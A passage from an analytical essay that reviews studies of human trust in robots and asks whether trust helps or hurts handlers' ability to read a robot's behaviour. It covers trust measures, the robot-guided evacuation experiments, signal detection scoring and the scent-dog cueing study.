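Researchers can measure attention by giving people a second task and seeing how well they do it while supervising the robot. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, used this method to compare people who had received an explanation of the robot's behaviour with people who had not. The explanation made a difference at first, but the effect faded over several trials. Participants' survey answers did not show these changes, and the researchers concluded that the second task was a subtler measure of trust. They may be right, but the two measures could also disagree because one of them is measuring something else, such as curiosity about an unfamiliar robot.

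Delegation, such as choosing autonomous mode over remote control, is a clearer decision than a glance at a screen. But a handler may delegate because they are tired or bad at driving the robot, and one who enjoys driving may refuse to delegate to a robot they trust completely.

Money can give people a reason to answer carefully. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 of their payment on either the robot or a coin toss. The researchers combined this choice with a confidence rating to get a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot). They call this perceived reliability, which is narrower than trust.

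The score fell by 3.4 points on average after a video in which the robot failed to grip the bottle, and by 2.5 after one in which it froze for 15 seconds, but rose by 0.2 after one in which it threw away a reusable thermos instead of the bottle. When asked whether the robot had succeeded, 42% of participants thought that the thermos video showed a success, so some of them probably kept betting on the robot because they hadn't noticed it fail, not because they forgave the mistake. The evidence that different failures affect the score differently is fairly weak (p = 0.068 after correction for multiple tests), but the thermos result is a reason for studies of trust to also check what people think they saw.

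### Estimating trust from the body

Physiological measures appeal to researchers because sensors can record continuously while the handler works. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* reports that lower skin conductance goes with higher trust in automation. Lower skin conductance also suggests lower mental load and less emotional arousal, so a low reading may reflect an easy task rather than trust in the robot. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) used questionnaires as its main measure partly because the relationship between bodily states and trust is complex.

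Two studies from 2025 tried to improve matters by using more detailed data. Rindfuss and colleagues recorded their 12 participants' heart activity, breathing, skin conductance and eye movements, and measured brain activity electrically and through changes in blood oxygen. On four different days, each participant worked with four versions of the satellite system, two that were right 67% of the time and two that were right 84% of the time. Every 45 seconds the task paused and the participant moved a slider to show how much they trusted the system, which produced 2,304 ratings.

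The researchers fitted a statistical model to five of the six trials in each session and tested it on the sixth. Its predictions accounted for 64% of the variation in the sixth-trial ratings, with a typical error of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good accuracy for ratings made so close together. However, the model used about 320 predictors on average, including participants' clicks, personality scores and backgrounds, so the 64% does not show how well body signals alone could predict the ratings.

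The test was also easier than it sounds, because the model had already been trained on data from the same person working with the same system on the same day. Some participants gave consistently high or low ratings, so a model can do fairly well by identifying the participant. When the researchers left a participant out of the training data, the predictions for that person got worse. For now, a team using this method with a new handler would first have to collect a lot of data on that handler.

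In *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming*, Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025) used only electrical brain activity to infer trust. Ten students supervised a simulated robot arm, supposedly on the International Space Station, as it placed coloured cubes on a rack. The arm was 90% accurate in some trials and 30% accurate in others. The students wore caps with 62 electrodes and moved a slider whenever their trust changed.

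The researchers built separate models for each student and compared two types of data: the strength of signals from five areas of the brain, and how closely signals from different places were synchronized. For one student, the synchronization data reduced the error by 55% to 67%, depending on which parts of the brain the model covered. For four others, the reduction was 8% or less. The comparison shows that the connections between brain areas contain useful information, but one student's model can't be used to predict whether another student would have the same pattern.

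Rindfuss and colleagues' model was less accurate for participants whose trust ratings swung sharply, and Bales and colleagues got their weakest results from students who moved the trust slider often and by large amounts. This is a serious limitation, because the main reason to use sensors instead of a questionnaire is to follow rapid changes.

It is also unclear whether the sensors detected surprise or a loss of trust, since the students could have felt both when the robot arm put a cube in the wrong place. A student who didn't notice the mistake would have had neither reaction, so brain activity that goes with falling trust may partly reflect whether the person read the robot correctly.

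These models also share the weaknesses of the measures used to train them. The two 2025 studies trained models to predict positions on a slider, so the models can be no better than self-report as a definition of trust. In *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022) tried to predict decisions instead. In their study, 38 students used advice from a software agent to plan crime prevention. The researchers found it feasible to predict from 15 seconds of earlier brain data whether a student would trust the agent. A method like this estimates reliance, and would have trouble distinguishing a student who trusted the agent from one who followed its advice for lack of a better idea.

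### Trust as a running score

Another approach is to estimate trust from the robot's record. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent a person's trust with a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the values from 0 to 1. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape. Successes increase α and failures increase β, and the predicted level of trust is the average of the curve:

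trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds a different weight to β. The weights and starting values vary from person to person, so Guo and Yang estimate them from each person's ratings, supplemented by earlier participants' ratings.

Suppose a handler starts with α and β both at 2, which gives a trust of 0.50. Each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 3 to β. After eight successes, α is 10 and β is still 2, so trust has risen to 10/12, or 0.83. One failure then raises β to 5, and trust falls to 10/15, or 0.67, which is half the gain from the eight successes. After 80 successes, the same failure would have lowered trust only from 0.98 to 0.94.

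The model thus reproduces two earlier findings: failures usually affect trust more than successes do, and trust settles with experience. Guo and Yang tested it on 39 people who had each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones and rated their trust after every one. The model received each person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. It did not suit people whose trust went up and down in ways that the drones' record didn't explain, or the four participants who almost always reported very low trust.

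The model assumes that the robot's reliability stays the same, which Guo and Yang list as a limitation. In the 2001 experiment with a diagnostic aid, people who had seen the aid get worse rated it lower than people who had only known it at its lower reliability. With the same weights and starting values for everyone, the model would predict the opposite, because the first group had seen a larger share of successes.

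The bigger problem for studying handlers is that the model uses only whether the robot succeeded on each run, not whether the handler understood the failure. Suppose the failure in the example was a stop at a doorway where there was no gas. One handler finds dust on the camera, wipes it off and has no reason to trust the gas sensor less. Another decides that the gas sensor is useless. The model gives both handlers a trust of 0.67.

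One could keep a separate score for each part of the robot, so that a dusty camera counted only against the camera. But someone would have to decide which part had failed, and if the handler blames the wrong part, their trust will follow the wrong score. The model can also be wrong if the handler doesn't notice the failure. A person who thought the thermos video showed a success might trust the robot more after watching it, while the model would lower its estimate of their trust.

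Sheidlower and colleagues found that people highly valued descriptions of how a robot tends to fail, in addition to its success rate. A handler could use such a description to recognise a failure, but this model does not include it.

### Asking what the robot is doing

Testing whether a handler can read a robot is simpler in principle than measuring trust, because there is a right answer. The pause-and-ask test that would have suited the Subterranean Challenge handlers also works on live runs, and it can cover more than why a robot stopped:

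- What will the robot do next? The rest of the run supplies the answer.
- Why did it do that? The answer comes from the robot's log, or from a cause set up in advance.
- Has it failed? The researcher compares the reply with what the robot was supposed to do.

The score needs to be compared with what someone could get by guessing. If a robot carries straight on after nine pauses out of ten, someone who always answers "straight on" will be right 90% of the time without reading the robot. The handler should therefore face a mixture of cases in which always giving the same answer doesn't work, and answer before seeing what the robot does.

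Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, measured participants' trust in a robot separately from their ability to predict its actions. Participants watched the robot open medicine bottles, some of which had safety caps. Most groups also saw some form of explanation. After two demonstrations, participants rated their trust in the robot. They then watched it work without explanations and, after each step, predicted its next action from eight options, where a random guess would be right 12.5% of the time.

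| What people saw during the demonstrations | Average trust rating | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 71.7 | 48% |
| Video and a summary in words | 70.1 | 59% |
| Video and the forces on the robot's gripper | 75.7 | 54% |
| Video and the robot's plan of action | 81.9 | 64% |
| Video, forces and plan | 82.6 | 64% |

The people who read a summary trusted the robot least, but they predicted its actions better than those who saw only the video or the forces. A researcher who measured only trust might have concluded that the summary was useless. The groups that saw the robot's plan scored highest on both trust and prediction, so the two can evidently rise together, but measuring one doesn't replace measuring the other. Results varied a lot within each group, so the exact order of the groups is not very certain.

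Later work has made prediction tests more demanding. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught 39 people how two simulated robots chose their routes across a grid. One robot had to deliver a package, and lost points for every move and for crossing mud. Participants then drew the route they expected in layouts they had not seen. Narayan scored each answer as right or wrong, but also calculated its "regret", the number of points by which the predicted route fell short of the robot's best one. Regret can therefore distinguish a participant who expects a slightly longer detour round the mud from one who has understood less and expects the robot to drive straight through it.

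Thirty of the participants took another test 24 to 36 hours later, which is useful because handlers have to remember their training. Some had learned by predicting routes, others had also explained their predictions, and others had corrected mistaken routes. The two groups that gave explanations improved slightly between the tests and the group that only predicted routes got slightly worse, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The study is more useful as a model of how to test people than as evidence for a teaching method.

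Narayan also asked participants whether each exercise had improved their understanding. In pilot sessions, people often found an exercise more informative when it confirmed what they already believed, so a high rating may only mean that the exercise matched the participant's expectations.

A person can predict what a robot will do without knowing why. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a social media feed ranked by a program, then asked them to predict which of two new posts the program would place higher. Participants could predict even very complex programs without knowing how they worked inside, if the ranking followed a single familiar idea that people applied in much the same way as the program did.

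This may be enough for a handler who only needs to know where the robot will go, but not for one deciding whether to send someone through a doorway. A handler who believes that doorways confuse the robot will correctly predict that it will stop at one with gas behind it, and may then send someone in. Asking the handler why the robot stopped would expose the mistake.

### Separating skill from a readiness to believe the robot

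When a handler says why the robot stopped, their answer depends partly on how willing they are to believe that it has found something. Signal detection theory, which researchers use to study how people detect faint or ambiguous signs, separates this willingness from skill. Sensitivity is how well a person tells two kinds of event apart, and response bias is how readily they report one of them regardless of the evidence.

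Suppose two handlers each watch 100 stops, 50 caused by hazards and 50 by faults, and have to say which is which. Handler B trusts the robot more than Handler A does, and tends to assume that it has stopped for a good reason. Calling a real hazard a hazard is a hit, and calling a fault a hazard is a false alarm. The two scores are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

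z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A higher d′ means greater sensitivity. A c of 0 means the handler has no bias, and a negative c means they lean towards "hazard".

| | Handler A | Handler B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards called "hazard" (of 50) | 40 (80%) | 48 (96%) |
| Faults called "hazard" (of 50) | 10 (20%) | 30 (60%) |
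| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 | 1.75 − 0.25 = 1.50 |
| Bias, c | 0 | −1.00 |
| Correct answers (of 100) | 80 | 68 |

B catches eight more hazards than A but gets 12 fewer answers right overall. Neither count alone is a good measure of how well B reads the robot, because the first makes B look better than A and the second exaggerates how much worse B is. With the same sensitivity but no bias, B would get about 77 answers right, so most of the gap in correct answers comes from B's readiness to say "hazard".

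A hundred stops are also too few to establish that B is less sensitive. The difference of 0.18 in d′ is less than half its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The difference in bias is about four times its standard error, so it is much less likely to be chance. A researcher would need many more stops or handlers to find out whether training had improved handlers' reading of the robot.

B's bias is not necessarily a fault. B misses eight fewer hazards than A but raises 20 more false alarms, so B does less harm if missing a hazard is more than two and a half times as bad as a false alarm, which is probably true for gas. Which handler does less harm also depends on how common hazards are. If only 10 stops in 100 were caused by hazards and the handlers kept the same habits, A would still get 80 right, but B would get about 46.

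A training course could shift a handler's bias without improving their sensitivity, especially if nearly all the stops in it were for hazards. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) describes training with a similar imbalance. The analysts trained on 50 AI-generated images and only seven real ones, which might have taught them just to answer "AI-generated" more often. But they became better at telling the images apart, with d′ rising by 0.36, while their bias shifted towards that answer by only 0.12, which was not statistically significant.

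The calculation fails if a handler makes no mistakes of one kind, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), which applied the method to people judging whether images showed a hazard, used a standard correction. The correction would count a perfect score on 50 hazards as 49.5 hits.

Researchers can analyse reliance in the same way. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) looked at cases in which a person's first judgement differed from an AI system's advice. It counted accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. In cases where a handler thinks a room is safe but the robot reports gas, bias would show how readily the handler defers to the robot, and sensitivity would show how well the handler can tell when it is right.

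Even then, bias can come from caution as well as trust. A handler who thinks the robot is unreliable may still answer "hazard" almost every time, because a missed leak could kill someone. To find out whether B's bias comes from trust or from caution, the researcher would have to ask B to rate their trust in the robot separately, preferably before the test, so that the rating doesn't depend on how well B thinks the test went.

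## Does greater trust make a handler read the robot better or worse?

A correlation between trust and skill at reading a robot wouldn't show that trust improves the skill. Suppose a researcher gives twenty handlers a trust questionnaire and a set of paused runs, and those who trust their robots most are also best at saying why the robots have stopped. The handlers may trust their robots because they can read them, or some may have better robots. Trust could even be making their reading worse, if something else is improving it by more.

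### Three explanations

On the learning account, handlers who trust the robot read it better because they use it more. They send it into more rooms, see more of what it does and come to know what its movements mean, while handlers who distrust it leave it in the van and don't learn to read it.

According to the complacency account, trust leads people to watch less. A handler who expects the robot to get things right turns to other work, misses the small signs that come before a failure, and may miss the failure too.

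On the common-cause account, some robots both work reliably and behave the same way each time. Handlers trust these robots because they work, and find them easier to predict because they are consistent. Trust and accuracy therefore rise together, even though trust has no effect on how well handlers read the robot.

To tell these accounts apart, a researcher has to raise some people's trust artificially, for example with good reviews, and leave the robot as it is. The accounts then predict different results:

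| Comparison | Learning | Complacency | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choose how much to use the robot | Those with raised trust use it more and read it better | Those with raised trust watch it less and read it worse | No difference in reading |
| Everyone sees the same runs but can look away | No difference in reading | Those with raised trust read it worse, especially its failures | No difference in reading |

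Greater trust may help new handlers read the robot better at first, because they have a lot to learn, but make them read it worse later, once the robot's work has become routine.

The researcher also has to score reading as sensitivity rather than plain accuracy. Someone who predicts success every time will be right more often about a reliable robot than an unreliable one, so plain accuracy could make the common-cause account look true even if nobody could read either robot.

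### What makes people trust a robot?

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) pooled ten studies that reported correlations with trust and eleven that compared groups. Trust correlated at 0.34 with the robot's performance, such as its reliability, but at only 0.09 with characteristics of the person. In the group comparisons, better performance raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations, though this figure comes from just two studies.

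An update, *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), confirmed that the robot, the person and the setting all matter. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Kalluri (2026) gives the updated correlation with performance as 0.60. But Kalluri gives the number of studies in the update as 69 in one place and 142 in another, so the correlation is best treated as provisional.

These results support half of the common-cause account, that people trust reliable robots more. They don't show the effects of trust, because the 2011 analysis left out studies in which researchers had manipulated it. Nor do they show that reliable robots are easier to read. A robot that always finds the gas but takes a different route each time is reliable but hard to predict. The best support for the other half of the account is probably Edmonds and colleagues' study of a bottle-opening robot. People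 who saw the robot's plan of action trusted it more and predicted it better, so one cause can produce both effects.

Trust can also rise without any improvement in performance. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had 80 students take turns with a robot dog to search an outdoor area for cubes that carried parts of a code. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. It was good at finding useful cubes for half of the students and found only one for the other half. In each half, some students had an attentive robot that followed them, danced when they found a useful cube and lowered its head when they didn't. The others' robot waited in place and ignored them.

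Students whose robot was attentive but bad at searching reported about as much trust as those whose robot searched well. Those whose robot searched badly and ignored them trusted it much less. The students then did nine puzzles on which the robot offered answers, five of them wrong. Students with the bad but attentive robot copied its wrong answers about as often as students with a good robot, and more often than students with the bad, inattentive one, though the last difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

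On average, the students rated the robots that searched badly as less competent, so they seem to have noticed the poor performance. Even so, the attentive robot's behaviour apparently made them more willing to follow it. The experiment shows that unearned trust can lead to over-reliance, but not that it makes people worse at reading a robot, because nobody asked the students to predict what the robot would do.

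### Does using a robot teach people to read it?

The learning account is most convincing when trust is low. Hancock and colleagues describe SWORD, a robot system sent to Iraq in 2007 to support combat operations. Soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to be safe. Their distrust may well have been justified, but it also left them no chance to learn when the robot would work. Other military robots never left their boxes, often because they had a bad reputation or looked complicated.

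A bad first experience can have the same effect. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes an experiment in which people recruited online had to escape from a virtual office maze under time pressure. Before each of two rounds, they chose whether to have a robot guide them. Some robots went straight to the exit, some wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it, and others led people to a corner with no exit and stopped.

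Poor guidance cut reported trust by 53%, and trust correlated strongly with whether people chose the robot (0.745). The robot performed the same way in both rounds, so people who gave up on a bad guide were right to do so, but they would not have found out if an update had repaired it between rounds.

Using a system doesn't always teach people what they need to know about it, though. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) summarises experiments by Dzindolet and others on automated decision aids. People who had never used the aid tended to assume it was good, and some relied on it when their own judgement was better. After working with it, they neglected it even when it outperformed them. Continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own eliminated this neglect.

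The feedback worked even when it did not reveal the aid's individual decisions, so people could learn how good the aid was overall without learning to recognise when it was wrong. This kind of learning is valuable because it calibrates trust, but it does not improve a person's ability to read the aid's behaviour. The learning account requires a handler to find out how each run turned out and connect the result with what the robot had done.

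### Does trust make people stop checking?

The idea that automation makes people less watchful long predates the robots in these studies. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest part, watching for the unexpected, while their skill at it declines. It also cites later work that describes complacency as reduced attention, with people looking less at whatever the automation is handling.

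*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem, automation bias, in which people accept a machine's recommendation instead of examining the evidence themselves. A complacent handler doesn't look at the camera picture, while one with automation bias may look, see haze in the room, and still accept the robot's all-clear. Looking more often would help only the complacent handler.

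In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) tracked both people's trust in a robot and their choices to check on its work. They asked 110 people to imagine leaving a cat at home with a feeding robot during a 28-day safari. Each day, participants chose between a jungle trip, with a video and interesting facts, and a boring drive to a village where they could check that the cat had been fed. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth.

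| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (out of 10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Checks per week | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

In the end, 58.2% of participants lost their cat. Under the rules, the cat survived if someone discovered the problem by the second missed meal, so checking every other day, or three to four times a week, would always have saved it. Participants averaged about that many checks at first, but too few by the third week.

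This seems to fit the complacency account, but another part of the experiment makes the cause less clear. Before the trip, half of the participants watched a video of the robot preparing food successfully, and the other half watched it fail. The successful demonstration produced much higher trust at first (6.5 compared with 3.5), and a small difference remained in the third week. If trust reduced checking, those who saw the robot succeed should have checked less, but Ullrich and colleagues found no significant difference in checks or in the number of dead cats.

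The difference in trust may have faded too quickly to affect checking. Participants may also have checked less because they had collected evidence that the robot worked, or because they were tired of the drive. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons other than trust that people rely on a system. Because this robot was out of sight, participants who checked it learned a fact but had no behaviour to interpret.

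Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, cite a 2024 study in which people fixed their gaze more and scanned their surroundings more actively after a violation of trust. This suggests that people watch less when their trust is high. But a failure gives people a reason to look around even if their trust hasn't changed, so the study doesn't establish that trust controls where they look.

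### How long does a failure keep people alert?

A failure can make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people overseeing software agents whose work could contain hidden defects. They found these defects more often straight after a visible failure, but the advantage shrank when the agent did one task correctly after that failure and before the defect.

Lebiere and colleagues' model of reliance offers one explanation. In the model, people decide whether to rely on automation by recalling what happened on similar occasions. The strength of a memory is

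log(Σ t^−d) + noise,

where t is the time since each occasion on which the event happened, Σ means adding these terms together, and d sets how quickly memories fade. Repeated and recent events therefore come to mind most easily.

Suppose a robot has failed once in 36 runs, a rate of 2.8%. Let d be 0.5, count time in runs, ignore the noise, and weight each outcome in proportion to the sum in brackets. The handler will then expect the robot to fail 9.4% of the time if the failure came on the latest run, but only 1.6% of the time if it came on the first. The same record can thus make the handler too wary just after a failure and too relaxed 35 runs later.

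Violette and colleagues found no evidence that a failure just before a success affected how much the success raised a robot arm's perceived reliability. Some participants watched the arm fail and then complete the task in the same video. When it froze before succeeding, its perceived reliability rose by 1.6 points, compared with 1.3 for a video with no failure. A robot that recovers by itself deserves some credit, but a handler who rates it as if it had never failed has little reason to ask why it froze.

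### Why did people follow a faulty robot through smoke?

The best-known case of over-reliance on a robot comes from a staged fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide volunteers to a meeting room, then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in by. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier.

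The robot's poor performance was fairly obvious. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the robot, which a hidden researcher controlled, had led some people into the wrong room and driven in circles. In smaller follow-up tests, it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. These tests brought the total to 42 volunteers, and Robinette told R&D World that only three of them left by the marked exit.

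In one follow-up, the robot directed six people towards a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Gizmodo Australia reports that two squeezed past the furniture, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the emergency exit. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again. The two who stayed beside it may have doubted it but not known what else to do.

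The back exit was real, and someone who thought the robot had information about the fire could reasonably have followed it there instead of taking a smoky hallway. The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations they considered, including that people may have known they were safe, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment. The results therefore show that people relied heavily on the robot, but it is unclear how much of that reliance came from trust.

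Later results differ a lot. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm around 112 unsuspecting people, and about 95% of them followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. Alan Wagner also worked on the earlier experiment, so this is not a fully independent replication. The published summary of the 2023 study also doesn't mention any earlier mistakes by the robot. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), Wagner describes another team's 2015 trial, in which a robot persuaded only about 12% of evacuees to follow it.

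After a robot had guided them badly, people in the virtual maze mostly abandoned it, while people in the smoke followed it. Wagner argues that researchers need to confirm simulation findings in physical trials because people behave differently under threat. The timing of the choice may also matter, since the maze participants decided before setting off, while the people in the smoke found the robot already pointing the way.

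The pilot tests for the maze are better evidence of how well people read the robot than either main experiment. Robinette and colleagues tried several ways for the robot to fail and had to drop most of them because people didn't recognise them as failures. When the robot circled an obstacle, people needed several loops to realise that something was wrong. When it searched everywhere except where the exit was, some followed it for more than 15 minutes. When it kept driving into a wall near the exit, people didn't understand that it was hitting the wall or that it had failed.

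These people had hardly any experience of the robot, so their mistakes are weak evidence of what a handler would do. But the mistakes show that someone can follow a failing robot without trusting it unusually highly, simply because the failure looks like normal work. They also limit what we can conclude from the 53% fall in trust, because the researchers had kept only failures that people could recognise, and trust may respond differently to failures that people can't.

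### Can sixty faultless runs prove a robot reliable?

A handler who finishes training with sixty successful runs has good reason to trust the robot, but less than it may seem. If the robot fails on a proportion p of runs, and each run is independent of the others, the chance of sixty successes in a row is (1 − p)^60. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

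(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

A robot that fails about once in every 20 runs could therefore have produced this record with a little luck. The limit also applies only to conditions like those in training:

| Training record | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 60 runs, no failures | 4.9% |
| 10 of those runs were in dust | 26% in dust |
| None were in smoke | Up to 100% in smoke |
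| 60 runs, but the handler would notice only half of any failures | 9.7% |
| 299 runs, no failures | 1.0% |

With the weights used earlier to illustrate Guo and Yang's trust model, sixty successes would bring a handler's trust to 0.97. That level might suit the practised conditions, but the handler may carry it into a smoke-filled building. Ullrich and colleagues argue that over-reliance often develops this way. Designers build and test a system for typical conditions, its successes there build trust, and people then start using it where it is more likely to fail.

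A handler who has seen the robot succeed sixty times and never fail can also only guess what a failure would look like. Each success could have raised their trust, but none gave them practice at recognising a failure. If the robot sometimes failed in training, the handler might trust it less but learn more about reading it. Trust and reading ability could therefore be negatively correlated even if neither affects the other.

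### When does distrust make things worse?

Handlers can also trust their robots too little. Lebiere and colleagues cite a study of anaesthesia in which health workers ignored many alarms because they thought the alarms were false. Ignoring a false alarm does no harm, but the habit can lead people to ignore a real one. A handler who has stopped believing a robot's gas warnings may likewise ignore a real one.

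Distrust can also lead people to interfere. The Subterranean Challenge handlers damaged their robots when they lost confidence and took over. Suppose a robot recovers on its own from 18 of every 20 stumbles, while a handler who grabs the joystick saves it from only 16. Taking over every time would double the falls from two to four. Intervening would make sense only if the handler could pick out the stumbles the robot was unlikely to recover from, which requires reading the robot well as well as being cautious.

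Intervening removes feedback too. A handler who takes over at every stumble never finds out that the robot would have stayed on its feet, so each rescue seems necessary. A handler who always accepts the robot's reports that a room is clear may never find out about a hazard it missed. Both can misjudge a robot for years. To correct these mistakes, someone has to let the robot continue after a stumble when that is safe, or check a room it has reported clear.

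### How much trust is enough?

Webb and Hunt propose that teams aim for sufficient trust rather than as much as possible. They call this "trust satisficing", from a word for settling for something good enough. How much trust a team needs depends on the task. A handler needs little trust to let a slow rover map an empty building, but a lot to let an unreliable drone fly near civilians.

If a handler's trust is too low for a task, the team can try to raise it. They can also reduce how much trust the task requires by giving the handler more control of the robot or assigning the job to someone else. If the robot is becoming a poor match for the task, Webb and Hunt suggest lowering the handler's trust, for example with a timely warning about what the robot can't do. At the doorway, a handler who doubts the robot's gas sensor could use a handheld detector, and the team could then proceed without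 persuading the handler that the sensor works.

This is a sensible correction to research that treats any loss of trust as damage to repair. Manor and colleagues suggest that a robotic arm in a warehouse could use attentive gestures to keep a worker's trust despite occasional errors. That may be harmless when the errors are minor and easy to see, but similar gestures from a gas-detecting robot could keep a handler's trust high when that trust ought to fall.

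But trust that is sufficient for a team to cooperate may still be poorly calibrated. A handler can trust a robot enough to send it into a building and be wrong about whether it can do the job, so the robot's reliability has to be established separately.

The plan also depends on estimating trust during a mission. Webb and Hunt want robots to estimate it from signs such as how often people override the robots and how closely they watch them. They suggest that greater reliance with fewer interventions may indicate robust trust. But a complacent handler also intervenes less, so the system would need some measure of whether the handler can still read the robot.

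### An experiment to separate the accounts

None of these experiments both varied people's trust and measured how well they read the robot. Reliability clearly raises trust, and people often check the robot less as they trust it more, but it is still unknown whether trust itself makes them read the robot better or worse.

A better experiment would give everyone the same search robot and use attentiveness to vary trust. Between runs, the robot would follow half of the participants around and respond to them, while for the others it would move about nearby for the same length of time without responding. It would behave identically during the searches, so the extra friendliness would not teach participants why it stops. The researchers would measure trust at every session, because an early difference could disappear, as it largely did in the cat experiment.

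Half of the people in each group would see a fixed set of runs. They would also have a second task, such as counting objects on another screen, so that they could look away from the robot. Forcing everyone to watch equally closely would prevent the change in attention that the complacency account predicts. An eye tracker would record how much they watched the robot. The other half would choose how often to use the robot, so that greater trust could lead to more experience with it.

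After several weeks, everyone would take the same pause-and-ask test on runs they had not seen, with equal numbers of stops for hazards and for faults. The researchers would score sensitivity (d′) and response bias separately. If the standard deviation of d′ between people were about 0.5, the researchers would need about 63 people in each of the four groups for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 between two groups.

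The results could support one of the accounts or a mixture of them. If people with raised trust did better only when they could choose how often to use the robot, that would support the learning account. If they watched the fixed runs less and had lower sensitivity, that would support the complacency account. Equal sensitivity throughout would fit the common-cause account, which the researchers could test further by repeating the experiment with a less regular robot. Raised trust might change only response bias, so that people answered "hazard" more often with no change in sensitivity.

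## Why do experienced handlers misread a partner they know well?

Handlers miss things when they stop watching, but even those who watch closely can see what they expect to see. The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that people believed could count. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to tiny, unintentional changes in the posture and faces of his trainer and the crowd. Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, point out that the onlookers also interpreted what they saw to fit their expectations.

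### A search with nothing to find

Lit and colleagues looked for such effects in 18 drug- and explosives-dog teams from law-enforcement agencies. According to UC Davis (2011), all the teams were certified, the dogs had two to seven years of experience, and some handlers had as many as 18 years.

The teams searched four rooms in a church that none of them had visited before. The researchers told the handlers that each room might contain up to three of their target scents, and that in two of the rooms a piece of red paper marked the scent's location. None of the rooms contained drugs or explosives, so every alert was wrong. One room had only the paper, one had hidden decoys (sausages and tennis balls), one had hidden decoys marked with paper, and one had neither.

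Each team searched every room twice, for five minutes each time. When a handler believed the dog had alerted, an observer wrote down the location. Over 144 searches, the handlers called 225 alerts. In *Cueing and Probable Cause*, a legal analysis of the study, Ensminger and Papet (2011) note that only 15% of the searches passed without an alert. One team seems to have made no mistakes.

The average number of alerts did not differ between the rooms, but the locations of the alerts did. In the rooms with red paper, handlers reported more alerts at the marked spots than elsewhere, and more at the paper than at the hidden food and toys. A dog might well investigate food, but only the handler knew what the paper was supposed to mean, so the pattern almost certainly came from the handlers.

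It is less clear how many of the 225 alerts the handlers' expectations caused. The handlers thought any of the rooms might contain a target, so the study had no comparison searches in which they expected to find nothing. Searches without alerts were more common in the unmarked rooms, but otherwise the paper markers seem to have changed where false alerts occurred more than they increased the number.

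Ensminger and Papet also suspect the dogs smelled something real. To make the deception convincing, an experimenter had carried containers of marijuana and gunpowder into each room at the start of the day and briefly set them down by the door. The containers could have left traces, and the study had no untouched room for comparison. But traces by the door would not explain why alerts clustered at the paper, and no dog alerted where the containers had stood.

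### Cueing the dog or misreading it

A false alert at the red paper could have happened in at least three ways:

- The handler lingered by the paper, and the dog responded by sitting down.
- The dog sniffed there for a moment, and the handler mistook this for an alert.
- The dog did nothing unusual, but the handler called an alert anyway.

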